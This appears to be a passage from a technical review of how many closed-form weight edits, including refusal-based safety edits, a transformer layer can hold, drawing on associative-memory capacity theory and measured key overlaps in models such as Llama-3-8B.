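ROME and MEMIT passed the forgetting test only because the model could no longer answer anything. The choice of model alone probably doesn't explain this, since Gupta and colleagues successfully used MEMIT to make factual edits in batches of 256 on Llama-2-7B. But the studies also differed in their targets and in how they applied the edits, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of refusing.

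Shortening the list helped a lot. Li and colleagues joined 80 questions into 16 groups of five and gave each group one refusal. To score the result, they added the Rouge1 score on other facts to one minus the Rouge1 score on the facts the model was meant to forget. A perfect result would score 2, and a broken model scores about 1. ROME reached 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63, close to AlphaEdit's 1.64.

### Why refusals add up

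The algebra of the simple memory suggests why a list of refusals may be harder on a layer than a list of facts. Suppose n edits share one residual r. The memory then adds

Δ = r k₁ᵀ + … + r kₙᵀ = r (k₁ + … + kₙ)ᵀ

This is a single outer product, so Δ has rank one however many edits went into it. For an unrelated prompt with key x, the output changes by

Δx = r (k₁·x + … + kₙ·x)

If x has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 keys, it receives 10r, or ten times the change intended for a dangerous prompt. With random keys in 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap is 1/√4096, or about 0.016, and is as likely to be negative as positive. The contributions therefore mostly cancel, and x receives about √100 × 0.016 = 0.16 of r. Real keys may fall anywhere between these cases, so only measurements on the model itself can establish the overlap.

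Edits to facts are less exposed to this buildup because their residuals differ. If the 100 residuals had the same length but pointed in unrelated directions, overlaps of 0.1 would change the output by about one residual's length instead of ten. LUNAR's edits all have the same residual because it adds the same vector everywhere. Edits that share only a value v, such as a dummy email address, have residuals v − Wkᵢ. These differ because the old outputs Wkᵢ differ, but their common part still accumulates.

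### How much least squares repairs

The least-squares formulas correct for overlap, so nobody would get ten times the intended change from them. How much remains depends on what causes the overlap. Suppose every key consists of a common part and a part of its own:

kᵢ = √0.1 u + √0.9 eᵢ

Here u is a direction that all the keys share, and the eᵢ are at right angles to u and to each other. Any two keys then overlap by 0.1. Let the unrelated prompt x have the same form. The exact batch formula without a covariance gives

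Δx = r · 0.1n / (0.9 + 0.1n)

For 100 edits this is 0.92 r, so x gets almost a full refusal. The formula gives the smallest weight change that makes all the edits work, and writing the refusal onto u contributes to every edit at once. If the residuals were unrelated, the same formula would change the output for x by only 0.09 of a residual's length. Raising MEMIT's λ doesn't help, because it weakens the refusal of listed prompts and of x in the same proportion.

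The covariance C does help if ordinary text also uses u. Suppose ordinary keys have the same form as well, with their own parts spread evenly over the other 4,095 directions. The result becomes

Δx = r · n / (4,095 + n)

which is 0.02 r for 100 edits and 0.20 r for 1,000. Chance overlaps between the keys' own parts would add an error of about 0.15 r for 100 edits, much as in the random case.

The requests on a safety list may well share a direction that ordinary text seldom uses. If u means roughly "this is about toxicology" and C is measured on Wikipedia, a question about first aid for poisoning could receive the 0.92. Measuring C on text full of toxicology would protect that question, but it would also stop the refusal from spreading to dangerous requests missing from the list.

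When the edits share a residual r, the least-squares update still has the form r qᵀ for some vector q. A hundred refusals therefore amount to one linear detector, in which q·x determines how strongly a prompt is pushed toward refusal. Capacity theory addresses how many prompts such a detector can sort correctly. Results from Liang and colleagues fit the idea that safety edits need few directions. On Llama-3.2-1B, a rank-4 update reduced the unsafe reply rate from 28.3 to 15.4 percent, and a rank-512 update reduced it to 16.2 percent.

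Li and colleagues also report a result that resembles the toxicology problem. They fine-tuned models on 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts until the models answered all of them correctly, then edited in refusals for 20. With AlphaEdit, the Rouge1 score on the remaining contracts fell from 1.0 to 0.25 on Llama2-7B and to 0.12 on Mistral-7B. The cause may be strongly overlapping keys, which questions this similar should have. Li and colleagues instead suggest that models store fine-tuned knowledge differently from pretrained knowledge. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

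### Stacking different safety edits

Evidence is missing on layers that hold several different kinds of closed-form safety edits, such as private-data removals together with refusals and a toxicity projection. The large tests repeat one kind of edit. Liang and colleagues combined their edit with MPO, a multilingual safety method that requires training. On Qwen2.5-3B, the combination produced 25 unsafe replies out of 313 in Bengali, compared with 112 for the edit alone and 67 for MPO alone. This result is encouraging, but MPO is not a closed-form edit, so the experiment doesn't test several such edits together.

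In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 papers and found only one method that edits weights, ProFS. They left it out of their experiments because it targets toxicity, which they considered outside their safety focus. Each combination they tested joined a prompting method, a method that changes activations while the model runs, and one that changes how the model picks words.

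Some evidence suggests that edits for different behaviours affect each other. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) rescaled 4 percent of the weights in each matrix to stop models from obeying orders to lie, and built a separate edit against orders to be sexist. The sexism edit reduced sexist answers from 57.9 to 24.3 percent on average across five models. It also made Llama-3.1-8B more honest when ordered to lie, although it was built without any prompts about lying. The researchers conclude that part of what they removed was a shared mechanism for following such orders. However, the edits also made some models worse at following harmless instructions about style.

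Estimates for larger numbers of safety edits have to rely on results from factual edits. These results may underestimate how well refusals work, since refusals with a common target reinforce one another. They probably also underestimate side effects, because CounterFact's edits have varied targets and mostly different subjects. A model that tolerates 3,000 factual edits might start refusing harmless questions after far fewer safety edits.

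## Estimating from theory how many edits fit

The theoretical capacity of a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns depends on the test of recall. It is 41 edits if the matrix must return the stored value with very little crosstalk, 4,096 if it must return the value exactly, about 630,000 if it must give the right answer the highest score, and about 2 million if it only has to put the right answer near the top of the list.

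d is the number of components in a key, n is the number of stored pairs, and log is the natural logarithm. The examples use d = 768 (the width of the smallest GPT-2 model), 4,096 (the width of Llama-3-8B), and 14,336 (the length of the keys that enter W₂ in Llama-3-8B). Most of the theorems assume that keys and values point in random directions and that the memory starts empty.

### Exact outputs

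If every stored key must return its value exactly, the limit is n = d, as it was for EMMET. With d + 1 keys, at least one is a linear combination of the rest. For example, if k₃ = 0.5k₁ + 0.5k₂, the layer's output for k₃ has to be 0.5v₁ + 0.5v₂, so an edit that assigns k₃ any other value fails.

The plain outer-product sum of 1972 reaches this limit only with orthogonal keys, but least squares can also reach it with overlapping ones.

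Exactness has a cost for every other input. Take n edits with random keys and random residuals of length 1, and use the smallest matrix that makes them all exact. For an unrelated random input of length 1, the squared length of the change in output averages

n / (d − n − 1)

This follows because the squared change to a random input's output averages 1/d of the total squared size of Δ. That total is the sum of the diagonal entries of (KᵀK)⁻¹, which average d/(d − n − 1) for normally distributed keys. With d = 4,096, the average squared change, relative to that of an intended edit, is 0.01 for 41 edits, 1 for 2,048 and 9 for 3,686. A layer filled to 90 percent of its exact limit would still pass every test of its own edits, but it would change unrelated outputs by three times the length of an intended edit.

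### Small crosstalk

A less strict test allows some crosstalk. The crosstalk energy at a key kⱼ is the squared length of the crosstalk there. If the values in a plain sum are orthogonal and have length 1, this energy equals the sum of the squared overlaps (kᵢ · kⱼ)² over all other keys kᵢ. For random values, the formula holds on average.

To find the average squared overlap of two random keys, rotate the space so that kⱼ points along the first axis. The overlap is then the first component of kᵢ. The d squared components of kᵢ add up to 1, and a random direction favours none of them, so each averages 1/d. The other n − 1 keys together contribute a crosstalk energy of

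(n − 1) / d

If this must not exceed 1 percent, the number of edits n can be at most 1 + 0.01d, which is 8 for d = 768, 41 for d = 4,096 and 144 for d = 14,336.

Better-arranged keys would allow more, up to a limit that Abdulla and colleagues derive for any keys at all. Write the overlaps of all pairs in an n × n grid G, with ones on the diagonal. Because the keys have only d components, G has at most d non-zero eigenvalues, and these add up to n, the sum of the diagonal. The squares of all the entries of G add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when the eigenvalues are equal, at n/d each, and it then comes to n²/d. Subtracting n for the diagonal and dividing by the number of keys gives

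average crosstalk energy ≥ n/d − 1

To keep the energy at or below ε², a memory can therefore hold at most

n ≤ d(1 + ε²)

At 1 percent, this is 775 edits for d = 768 and 4,136 for d = 4,096, about a hundred times the figures for random keys. But an editor can't arrange the keys, because the model computes them from the prompts.

Abdulla and colleagues checked both results in simulations with d = 1,024. Random keys gave a crosstalk energy of 0.25 for 256 pairs, 1.00 for 1,024 and 4.00 for 4,096, as the formula predicts. Keys generated to imitate the output of a text encoder, with one direction common to all and 64 topic directions, raised the energy by a factor of 4.2 to 4.5. The number of pairs that fit within an energy of 0.25 fell from 257 to 58, and subtracting the average key raised it to 101.

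Limiting crosstalk energy to one percent is a demanding standard. When the values are unrelated, the cosine between the recalled value and the stored one is about 1/√(1 + crosstalk energy), so an energy of 0.01 means a cosine of 0.995. Accepting a cosine of 0.95 would allow an energy of 0.108, which raises the limit from 41 edits to 443 for d = 4,096.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, extend this formula to a memory that first passes its input through R random non-linear features, much as a feed-forward block widens its input before W₂. The energy splits into two parts:

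(n − 1)/R + Σ Kᵢⱼ²

where Kᵢⱼ is the similarity that would remain between two inputs if the number of features were unlimited. Extra width reduces only the first part. If 100 inputs all have similarities of 0.1, the second part is 0.99, and the cosine can't exceed 0.71 in a layer of any width. Predictions from this theory closely matched recall measured on image features from several vision models and on medical scans.

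That ceiling applies to the plain sum. Least squares can cancel overlap among the stored keys while n is below d, but not their overlap with unlisted inputs. By the formula for exact edits, keeping the disturbance of a random unlisted input within 1 percent allows 7, 40 and 141 edits, close to the 8, 41 and 144 for the plain sum. Someone planning edits can therefore best use the small-crosstalk limit to estimate how many edits fit before side effects on other inputs grow too large.

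### The highest score

The same simulations also show that crosstalk may matter little. With 4,096 random keys in 1,024 dimensions, the crosstalk was twice as long as the value it was added to. Abdulla and colleagues still identified the right value every time by choosing the stored value closest to each output. With the text-like keys, they identified it 99.5 percent of the time.

A language model chooses its next token in a similar way. It scores each candidate by comparing its final vector with that candidate's vector. An error in the output does no harm as long as the right candidate still scores highest.

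Barnfield and colleagues prove exactly how many pairs a d × d matrix can hold by this standard. They draw n keys and n values at random, with lengths close to 1, and count a pair as recalled if its own value scores higher than all the other n − 1. The threshold is

d² = 2 n log n

If d² exceeds the right-hand side by any fixed percentage, the probability that some matrix recalls every pair approaches 1 as the memory grows. No matrix recalls every pair if d² falls short by any fixed percentage.

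A short calculation with the plain sum explains the formula. The score of a wrong value vⱼ at the key kᵢ is the sum of (vⱼ · vₘ)(kₘ · kᵢ) over all stored pairs m. A dot product of two random vectors is typically about 1/√d, so each term is about 1/d, with a random sign. The n terms add up to about √n/d, while the right value scores about 1. The right value has to beat the highest of n − 1 competitors, and the highest of n normally distributed numbers is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above their mean. The two scores are level when

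(√n / d) · √(2 log n) = 1

which is the threshold. It puts the capacity at about 29,000 pairs for d = 768 and 630,000 for d = 4,096.

For d = 4,096, this is about 630,000 pairs, or 15,000 times the 41 edits that fit within 1 percent crosstalk. The crosstalk energy is then 154, so the crosstalk vector is more than 12 times as long as the right value. But it points in a random direction among 4,096 dimensions, and only the part along a wrong answer's own vector raises that answer's score, typically by 12.4/√4,096, or 0.19. The largest increase among 630,000 wrong answers is about 5.2 times that, enough to match the right answer's score.

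The gap is the product of three factors. Allowing a crosstalk energy of 1 instead of 0.01 multiplies the capacity by 100, and counting only the error along one direction multiplies it by 4,096. Having to beat the strongest competitor divides it by 2 log n, or about 27.

### Why the best matrix beats a plain sum

The calculation above is for a typical key, but the test requires every key to succeed. Barnfield and colleagues show that the plain sum achieves this only when d² exceeds 8 n log n, which lowers its capacity to about 8,200 pairs for d = 768 and 174,000 for d = 4,096.

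Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, explain how the best matrix stores more pairs than a plain sum. If the scores are scaled so that those of wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1, the highest wrong answer for a key scores about √(2 log n). In a plain sum, the scores of the right answers vary just as much, so the lowest of them is about √(2 log n) below their average. For that answer to win too, the average must be about 2√(2 log n), twice what a typical key needs. In the best matrix, the right answers all score just above √(2 log n), so no capacity is used to raise scores that already win. Halving the required average score allows about four times as many pairs.

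Giorlandino and colleagues derived the capacity using a simplified problem in which each key has a separate set of wrong answers. Matrices trained on the simplified and original problems reached the same accuracy and had similar distributions of scores. The simplification also let them calculate the effect of limiting the matrix's rank. The maximum load, n log n / d², falls from 0.50 at full rank to 0.46 at half rank and 0.31 at quarter rank. They proved that the original problem can also reach the two lower figures, but it is still unknown whether it can exceed them.

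Barnfield and colleagues prove that their threshold can be reached by correcting the errors of a plain sum. Their construction reserves some of the coordinates and stores all the pairs as a plain sum in the rest. Near the threshold, most keys already return the right answer. For the few that fail or barely succeed, the construction adds outer products in the reserved coordinates, each just strong enough to restore the margin. The reserved fraction of the coordinates, 1/(log n)^(1/8), shrinks to zero as n grows, but it is still 72 percent for 630,000 pairs, so the proof doesn't give a practical method.

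The proof that no matrix can do better is geometric. A matrix W recalls every pair only if (vᵢ − vⱼ)ᵀ W kᵢ is positive for each key kᵢ and each wrong value vⱼ. This expression is the dot product of W with the matrix (vᵢ − vⱼ)kᵢᵀ, treating both as long vectors. Barnfield and colleagues show that when there are too many pairs, some positive multiples of these matrices add up to zero. The same multiples of the dot products then also add up to zero. That is impossible if the dot products are all positive, so no W can recall every pair.

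Closed-form editing probably reaches only the lower capacity. When n is much larger than d and the keys are random, KKᵀ is close to n/d times the identity matrix. The inverse in the least-squares formula then mostly rescales the plain sum and leaves the ranking of the answers almost unchanged. To come close to the threshold of 2 n log n, both groups trained their matrices step by step on an objective that favors scoring the right answer above the others.

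### Near the top of the list

Barnfield and colleagues also study a weaker test, which asks only that the right answer be among the top fraction r of all n candidates. To make the problem tractable, they require its score to exceed the average score of the competitors in that top fraction. This is slightly stricter, so the resulting capacities are on the safe side. For large memories, the limit is

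n/d² = 1 / [(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)], with κ = φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − r)) / r

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The number κ is the average of the top fraction r of that distribution. For r = 1 percent it is 2.67, and the formula gives n = 0.123 d², or about 2.1 million pairs for d = 4,096. For r = 10 percent, the result is 0.246 d², or 4.1 million. The factor log n has disappeared because the right answer no longer has to beat the single strongest competitor. Below the limit, recall can succeed for all but a vanishing share of the keys.

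The top 1 percent of 2.1 million candidates still contains 21,000 answers. Barnfield and colleagues suggest such a coarse result can be useful in the middle of a network, where later layers can refine it. It would not be enough for an edit that must make the first word of a reply a refusal.

| Test of recall | d = 768 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Crosstalk energy of at most 1%, random keys, plain sum | 8 | 41 |
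| Exact output, linearly independent keys | 768 | 4,096 |
| Crosstalk energy of at most 1%, best possible keys | 775 | 4,136 |
| Highest score, plain sum | 8,200 | 174,000 |
| Highest score, best matrix | 29,000 | 630,000 |
| Top 1% of candidates, best matrix | 73,000 | 2.1 million |

### Hopfield networks and non-linear recall

The best-known capacity result in this field is far lower than most of these. A Hopfield network, the memory model John Hopfield proposed in 1982, holds about 0.14d patterns, or about 573 for d = 4,096. Its task is harder because it must restore a pattern of d plus and minus signs instead of choosing from a fixed list.

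The two results are closer when measured in bits. A Hopfield pattern contains d bits, so the network stores about 0.14d² bits. Choosing one of 630,000 answers takes about 19 bits, so 630,000 such choices take 0.72d² bits. Both memories therefore hold bits in proportion to their number of weights, and more edits fit than patterns because each edit needs fewer bits.

A non-linear step during recall can greatly raise the number of pairs a memory can hold by making small overlaps even smaller. Cubing an overlap of 0.1, for example, reduces it to 0.001. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of recall for random keys. The noise-to-signal ratio is about n/d for linear recall and n/(2d) if the memory ignores negative overlaps, as the ReLU function in many feed-forward blocks does. With the exponential function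 that attention uses, the ratio is about n/e^(2(√d − 1)). For d = 128, noise equals signal at 128 pairs with linear recall and at about 900 million pairs with exponential recall.

Measurements show that dense associative memories, which extend the Hopfield network with a sharper non-linearity, can store far more patterns than the original. In *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (2026), a network of 500 units stored 16,915 patterns, compared with a Hopfield limit of 70. Storage counted as successful if at least 95 percent of 40 trials recovered the pattern after 15 percent of it had been corrupted. Capacity grew roughly as 0.016 N^2.23, where N is the number of units.

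Closed-form edits get little of this benefit, because they change W₂, which comes after the block's non-linear function. That function does, however, allow a wider middle layer to raise capacity without adding components to the inputs. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) shows that a block with inputs of d components and a middle layer of width m can store about md pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is no better per weight than a linear memory.

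The way the block computes its keys can also change the constant considerably. Garcia and colleagues found that a standard fact-storing block needed between 10 and 104 times as many parameters as one they had adapted to the data, for the same number of facts.

### When many edits share one answer

The theorems about the highest score assume that every key has its own answer. Nichani and colleagues warn that without this assumption, the capacity of a linear memory can fall from order d² to order d. They cite work by Cabannes and colleagues on memories with many inputs but a small, fixed number of outputs. A list of refusals is an extreme case of such a memory.

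The crosstalk formula explains the drop. When the values are all different, each term of a wrong answer's score is a small overlap between values multiplied by a small overlap between keys. When two pairs share a value, the overlap between their values is 1, so the term is just the overlap between keys, and the noise in the score rises from √n/d to about √(n/d).

Suppose a plain sum stores n random prompts, half with the value "refuse" and half with "answer". For every prompt to get the right decision, √(n/d) · √(2 log n) must be below 1, so n log n must be less than d/2. This allows about 86 prompts for d = 768, 350 for d = 4,096 and 1,030 for d = 14,336. If each prompt had a different answer, the plain sum could hold 174,000 prompts for d = 4,096.

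A better choice of weights helps here too. A list of refusals that share a residual amounts to one linear detector, and Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a linear detector can sort about 2d random points into two arbitrary groups. For d = 14,336, that is about 28,672 prompts, including the harmless ones that the model must still answer.

A widely used chat model receives many more harmless prompts than that, so no detector could sort them all correctly if their keys were random. Refusal edits can work at that scale only because dangerous and harmless requests tend to have keys in different regions. The hard cases are probably requests near the boundary between those regions, such as questions about first aid for poisoning.

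### How an edited layer differs from the theory

**The matrix is rectangular.** In Llama-3-8B, W₂ has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns. In the calculation for the highest score, values overlap by about 1/√4,096 and keys by about 1/√14,336, so the product of the two dimensions replaces d². This raises the estimate from 630,000 to about 2.0 million pairs. Barnfield and colleagues prove their theorem only for square matrices, but the result of Nichani and colleagues for blocks of width m also depends on the product of the dimensions.

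**The layer is finite.** The theorems describe the limit of infinitely large memories, and real ones approach it slowly. In the experiments of both groups, matrices with a few hundred dimensions stored more pairs than the formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a more accurate threshold,

d² = n (2 log n − 3 log log n)

which fits their simulations well. It would raise the capacity from 29,000 to about 42,000 pairs for d = 768, and from 630,000 to about 860,000 for d = 4,096.

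**The keys are not random.** Giorlandino and colleagues point out that if keys merely vary more in some directions than in others, the threshold stays the same, because the best matrix can undo the stretching. This is the same whitening that C⁻¹ performs in the editing formulas. However, no rescaling of the whole space can separate two prompts with nearly the same key. *Effects of Feature Correlations on Associative Memory Capacity* (Bielmeier and Friedland, 2025) reports experiments on dense memories that varied the distance between patterns and the correlations between their features separately. Capacity grew exponentially with the distance, while the correlations reduced it only slightly. If the same holds for edited layers, a few pairs of nearly identical keys in a list of edits may matter more than moderate overlap throughout.

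**What the layer learned in training also counts towards n.** Nobody knows how many pairs that is. If training has used most of the capacity, the room left for edits could be a small part of any figure in the table.

The highest-score test also assumes that nothing else affects the decision. In a transformer, the output of W₂ is added to a running total to which every other layer contributes. Crosstalk 12 times as long as a value is harmless in the theorem, but in a real model it would probably overwhelm the other layers' contributions. Least squares avoids this by making the edits weaker. With 174,000 random keys and d = 4,096, it returns each value at only 2.4 percent of the intended strength, which may be too weak to override the model's existing answer. A single trained layer is therefore unlikely to reach the six-figure capacities, even with random keys. A closer estimate has to start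 from the keys the layer actually receives and how much they overlap.

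## Measuring how much room a trained layer has

Before changing any weights, someone planning edits can measure how much the edits' keys overlap. This requires the model, the list of prompts and a sample of ordinary text. It doesn't require the values, so it can be done before the slow search for them. The result is a forecast of which edits will work, which will interfere with each other, and how much the edits will affect the model's behavior on other text.

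### Collecting the keys

The key of a planned edit is the vector that enters W₂ when the model runs on the edit's prompt, recorded at the token and with the lead-ins that the editing method will use. *MuEdit* (2026) notes that in gated blocks this is the vector after gating. The measurement should also include harmless prompts close to the edits, such as questions about first aid for poisoning, because the model's answers to them are likely to get worse first.

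The covariance C is estimated from ordinary text. MEMIT's sample of Wikipedia yielded about 44 million keys per layer, and processing it for GPT-J took 36 hours on one GPU, according to Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*. *LOKI* (2026) estimates that layer 4 of Llama-3-8B takes 52 minutes on an A100 and 22 minutes on the newer H200.

Gupta and colleagues found that editing needs far fewer keys. C has an inverse only if the sample contains about as many independent keys as a key has components. They recommend ten times that number, or about 164,000 keys for GPT-J. With only the minimum, C sometimes had no inverse for Llama-2-7B, which suggests that the model's keys are highly correlated.

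A sample large enough for editing may still be too small for measurement. With ten independent random keys per component, the estimate of C⁻¹ is about 11 percent too large on average, and a covariance that is the same in every direction would seem to vary almost fourfold between its weakest and strongest directions. With two keys per component, the estimate of C⁻¹ is on average twice the true value. Measuring on the full sample is therefore safer.

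### Overlaps before and after whitening

Let the columns of K be the keys of the planned edits. Dividing the entries of KᵀK by the lengths of the keys gives the plain cosines. The whitened dot products are the entries of

G = KᵀC⁻¹K

The diagonal entry of G, sᵢ = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ, is the squared length of key i after whitening. Dividing row i of G by sᵢ gives p(kᵢ, kⱼ), the fraction of edit i's residual that an exact edit would add to the output for key j. For 10,000 edits, G has 100 million entries, which is practical to compute in full.

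How far plain cosines depart from whitened ones depends on how unevenly ordinary text uses the different directions, which the eigenvalues of C record. For ordinary keys of similar length, the average squared cosine is about 1/d_eff, where

d_eff = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of their squares)

For C = diag(4, 1), d_eff is 25/17, so the keys behave as if they had about 1.5 dimensions instead of 2. After whitening, all the eigenvalues of C are 1, so d_eff equals d.

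Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this spectrum at layer 8 of Llama-3-8B and GPT-J in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*. The largest 1 percent of the key matrix's singular values (about 143 of 14,336 in Llama-3-8B) made up more than 23 percent of the sum of all the singular values. The eigenvalues of C are proportional to the squares of these singular values, so the same directions account for an even larger share of the variance.

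A spectrum this uneven makes plain cosines a poor substitute for whitened ones. In *AnyEdit++*, Tian, He and colleagues (2026) edit long passages in pieces, each with its own key. They prove that the crosstalk between two pieces is limited by a term containing the inverse of λC + KKᵀ, then treat that term as proportional to the plain cosine, which is valid only if the inverse scales all directions about equally. Plain cosines were still somewhat informative in their experiments. Cutting the text at surprising words rather than at fixed lengths gave keys with lower cosines, and the edited Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the target passages somewhat better.

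*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) argues that C⁻¹ distorts edits that share a subject. Even if that is right, whitened overlaps still predict what ROME and MEMIT will do, because the overlaps come from those methods' formulas.

A spectrum is useful only if it describes the vectors that enter W₂. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective rank of 3,099 out of 4,096 at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and 1,023 at layer 31. Those figures are for the model's 4,096-component hidden representations, so they don't give the number of free directions among the 14,336-component keys that enter W₂.

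### Forecasting each edit

In a single layer, MEMIT makes a fraction s/(λ + s) of the requested change. Liu and colleagues call the ratio s/λ the edit's "editability" and tested a version of it on 10,000 CounterFact edits. Edits with a low ratio tended to fail but did little harm to neighbouring facts, while those with a high ratio usually worked but did more harm. The standard λ of 15,000 was too strong for Llama-3-8B, where many edits failed, and too weak for GPT-J, where edits damaged neighbouring facts.

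The formula explains the link between success and harm. Averaged over ordinary text, the squared disturbance from one MEMIT edit is

‖r‖² s / (λ + s)²

This rises with s until s equals λ. Below that point, a key that makes an edit more effective also makes it more disruptive.

To use the forecast, Liu and colleagues set λ separately for each edit to keep s/λ constant. This change alone raised EMMET's efficacy after 10,000 sequential edits to GPT-J from 54.6 to 77.5 percent. They caution that their theorem covers single edits and doesn't account for conflicts within a batch.

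For a whole batch, MEMIT's formula can be rearranged to give the change in output for any key x:

Δx = R (λI + G)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹x

Everything except R depends only on keys. If all the edits share one residual, as refusals roughly do, R isn't needed, because the entries of (λI + G)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹x add up to the fraction of a full refusal that x will receive. In the toy layer with two refusals and one harmless request, the sum is 0.88 without a covariance and 0.37 with C = diag(4, 1, 1), matching the amounts of "refuse" the harmless request received. Before editing, a planner can run this check on thousands of harmless prompts to find the ones most at risk.

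### Overlaps in real models

Hu and colleagues extended ROME's formula from one edit to a sequence. Every step adds an update computed with the same C, so after n edits the output for an unedited key kⱼ has changed by

Σ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) rᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, n

where rᵢ is the residual at the time of edit i. For the key of an edit, the sum runs only over later edits, because the edit itself set the output to the right value. The oldest edits therefore suffer most.

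Hu and colleagues then measured p for every pair among 128 CounterFact subjects, in every layer of 11 GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama models. They found overlaps in every layer. The values peaked sharply at zero and had heavy tails, so most pairs barely interacted and a few interacted strongly. Kurtosis, which is high when extreme values account for much of the spread, tended to rise with model size within a family and was higher in early layers than in late ones. They conclude that larger models store facts with less overlap.

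Kurtosis is weak evidence for that conclusion, because multiplying every overlap by ten would leave it unchanged. The average squared overlap would be a better measure. The heat maps of the first layer look cleaner in larger models, which fits the conclusion. The peak at zero is partly a product of whitening, so the tails are more informative. For any key, the average of p² over the text used to compute C is exactly 1/s, whatever the model has learned.

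Some of the strongest overlaps were between "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky", and between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". Both pairs reached 1.00 in GPT-J's first layer, so editing one man's native language there would also change the other's. Hu and colleagues attribute this to related meanings, but a simpler explanation is that each pair ends in the same characters, and a first-layer key depends mostly on the last token. Overlaps should therefore be measured at the layer that will be edited.

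A sample of 128 shows the typical overlap but is likely to miss rare collisions. If a list of 10,000 edits contains one pair with nearly the same key, a random sample of 128 has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of including both. Finding such pairs reliably requires the full G.

### The same edits with a different key

The token where a method reads the key can matter more than the size of the layer. In their BetaEdit experiments, Liu and colleagues made the same kind of CounterFact edits one at a time, reading the key at either the last token of the subject or the last token of the prompt. They also compared history-aware editing, which penalises each update for disturbing earlier edits' keys, with editing that ignores history. The table gives efficacy on Llama-3-8B, in percent.

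| Key read at | History-aware | After 300 edits | After 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Yes | 96.8 | 95.6 |
| Subject | No | 79.7 | 0 |
| Last token | Yes | 54.7 | 0 |
| Last token | No | 26.3 | 0 |

The last token of a prompt is often a common word such as "is", so the keys of many unrelated edits are similar there. History-aware editing can't fully compensate, because an update that avoids the earlier keys can use only the small part of its own key that differs from them. With keys at the last token, the model's MMLU score had fallen to 49.5 after 300 edits, compared with 60.1 for keys at the subject. Qwen3-4B and GPT-J showed the same pattern.

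The layers were identical in all four rows, so no formula based only on their dimensions could have predicted the difference. The result also raises a concern about safety edits, many of which have no named subject. If someone keys a list of refusals at the end of each request, the keys may overlap much more than those in the factual benchmarks.

### The claim that about 13 edits fit

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, proposes a limit that needs no measurement of the planned keys:

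K* = τ√d / (cη(1 − 1/α))

Here τ is the largest acceptable disturbance, η is the average length of a residual, c/√d is the typical overlap of two keys, and α is the number of features the model stores per dimension. The share of features that no correction can protect is roughly 1 − 1/α. For Llama-2-7B, Guo uses d = 4,096, τ = 0.1, c = 1.10, η = 0.87 and α = 2.1, which gives 12.8 edits. Guo recommends retraining beyond that number.

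The result depends on how disturbances add up. With these numbers, one edit changes the output for another key by about

a = cη(1 − 1/α)/√d = 0.0078

If every edit pushes that output in the same direction, K edits change it by Ka. Setting Ka = τ gives Guo's formula. If the directions are unrelated, the disturbances partly cancel and the total grows only as √K · a. Setting that equal to τ gives

K = τ²d / (c²η²(1 − 1/α)²)

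This is the square of K*, or 163 edits, and it grows in proportion to d rather than √d. Apart from the constants, it is the same limit as the 41 edits that fit within 1 percent crosstalk energy.

Guo's proof assumes independent edits and finds that the variance of the total disturbance grows as K, which means its typical size grows as √K. Yet the proof ends with the edit budget for disturbances that all point the same way. It cites Markov's inequality for this step, but that inequality puts an upper limit on the probability of a large disturbance, so it can show that a given number of edits is probably safe but not that a larger number is unsafe.

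Real edits probably fall between the two cases. If the disturbances have an average cosine of ρ, the budget satisfies

K + K(K − 1)ρ = (τ/a)²

This gives 163 edits for ρ = 0, 87 for ρ = 0.01 and 36 for ρ = 0.1, so even a weak common direction greatly reduces the number of edits that fit. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) found that in models that handle both images and text, successive updates increasingly changed the same weights and mostly pushed them the same way. The overlaps measured by Hu and colleagues average zero, which suggests that the effects cancel. But the average over all pairs can be zero even if the average for some prompts is positive, and on those prompts refusals add up.

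The formula also uses the wrong width, 4,096. The keys that enter W₂ in Llama-2-7B have 11,008 components. With the other constants unchanged, the budget becomes 21 edits if the disturbances align and 438 if they are unrelated.

Guo's measurements are better evidence for the √d rule than the proof is. Guo found that GPT-2 Small tolerates about 5 edits, GPT-2 Medium 6, Pythia-1.4B 9 and Llama-2-7B 13. From the smallest model to the largest, the width grows by a factor of 5.3 and the number of tolerable edits by 2.6, which is much closer to √5.3 ≈ 2.3 than to 5.3. So unprotected ROME edits may well accumulate in a consistent direction.

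Measured retention falls by roughly one percentage point per edit, with no sharp drop at 13 edits. With ROME on Llama-2-7B, the model retained 99.1 percent of 5,000 trivia facts after one edit, 90.8 percent after 10, 84.1 percent after 15 and 58.1 percent after 50. The budget marks where retention falls below about 90 percent, so it depends on the tolerance τ. Guo notes that values of τ from 0.05 to 0.15 give budgets from 6 to 19.

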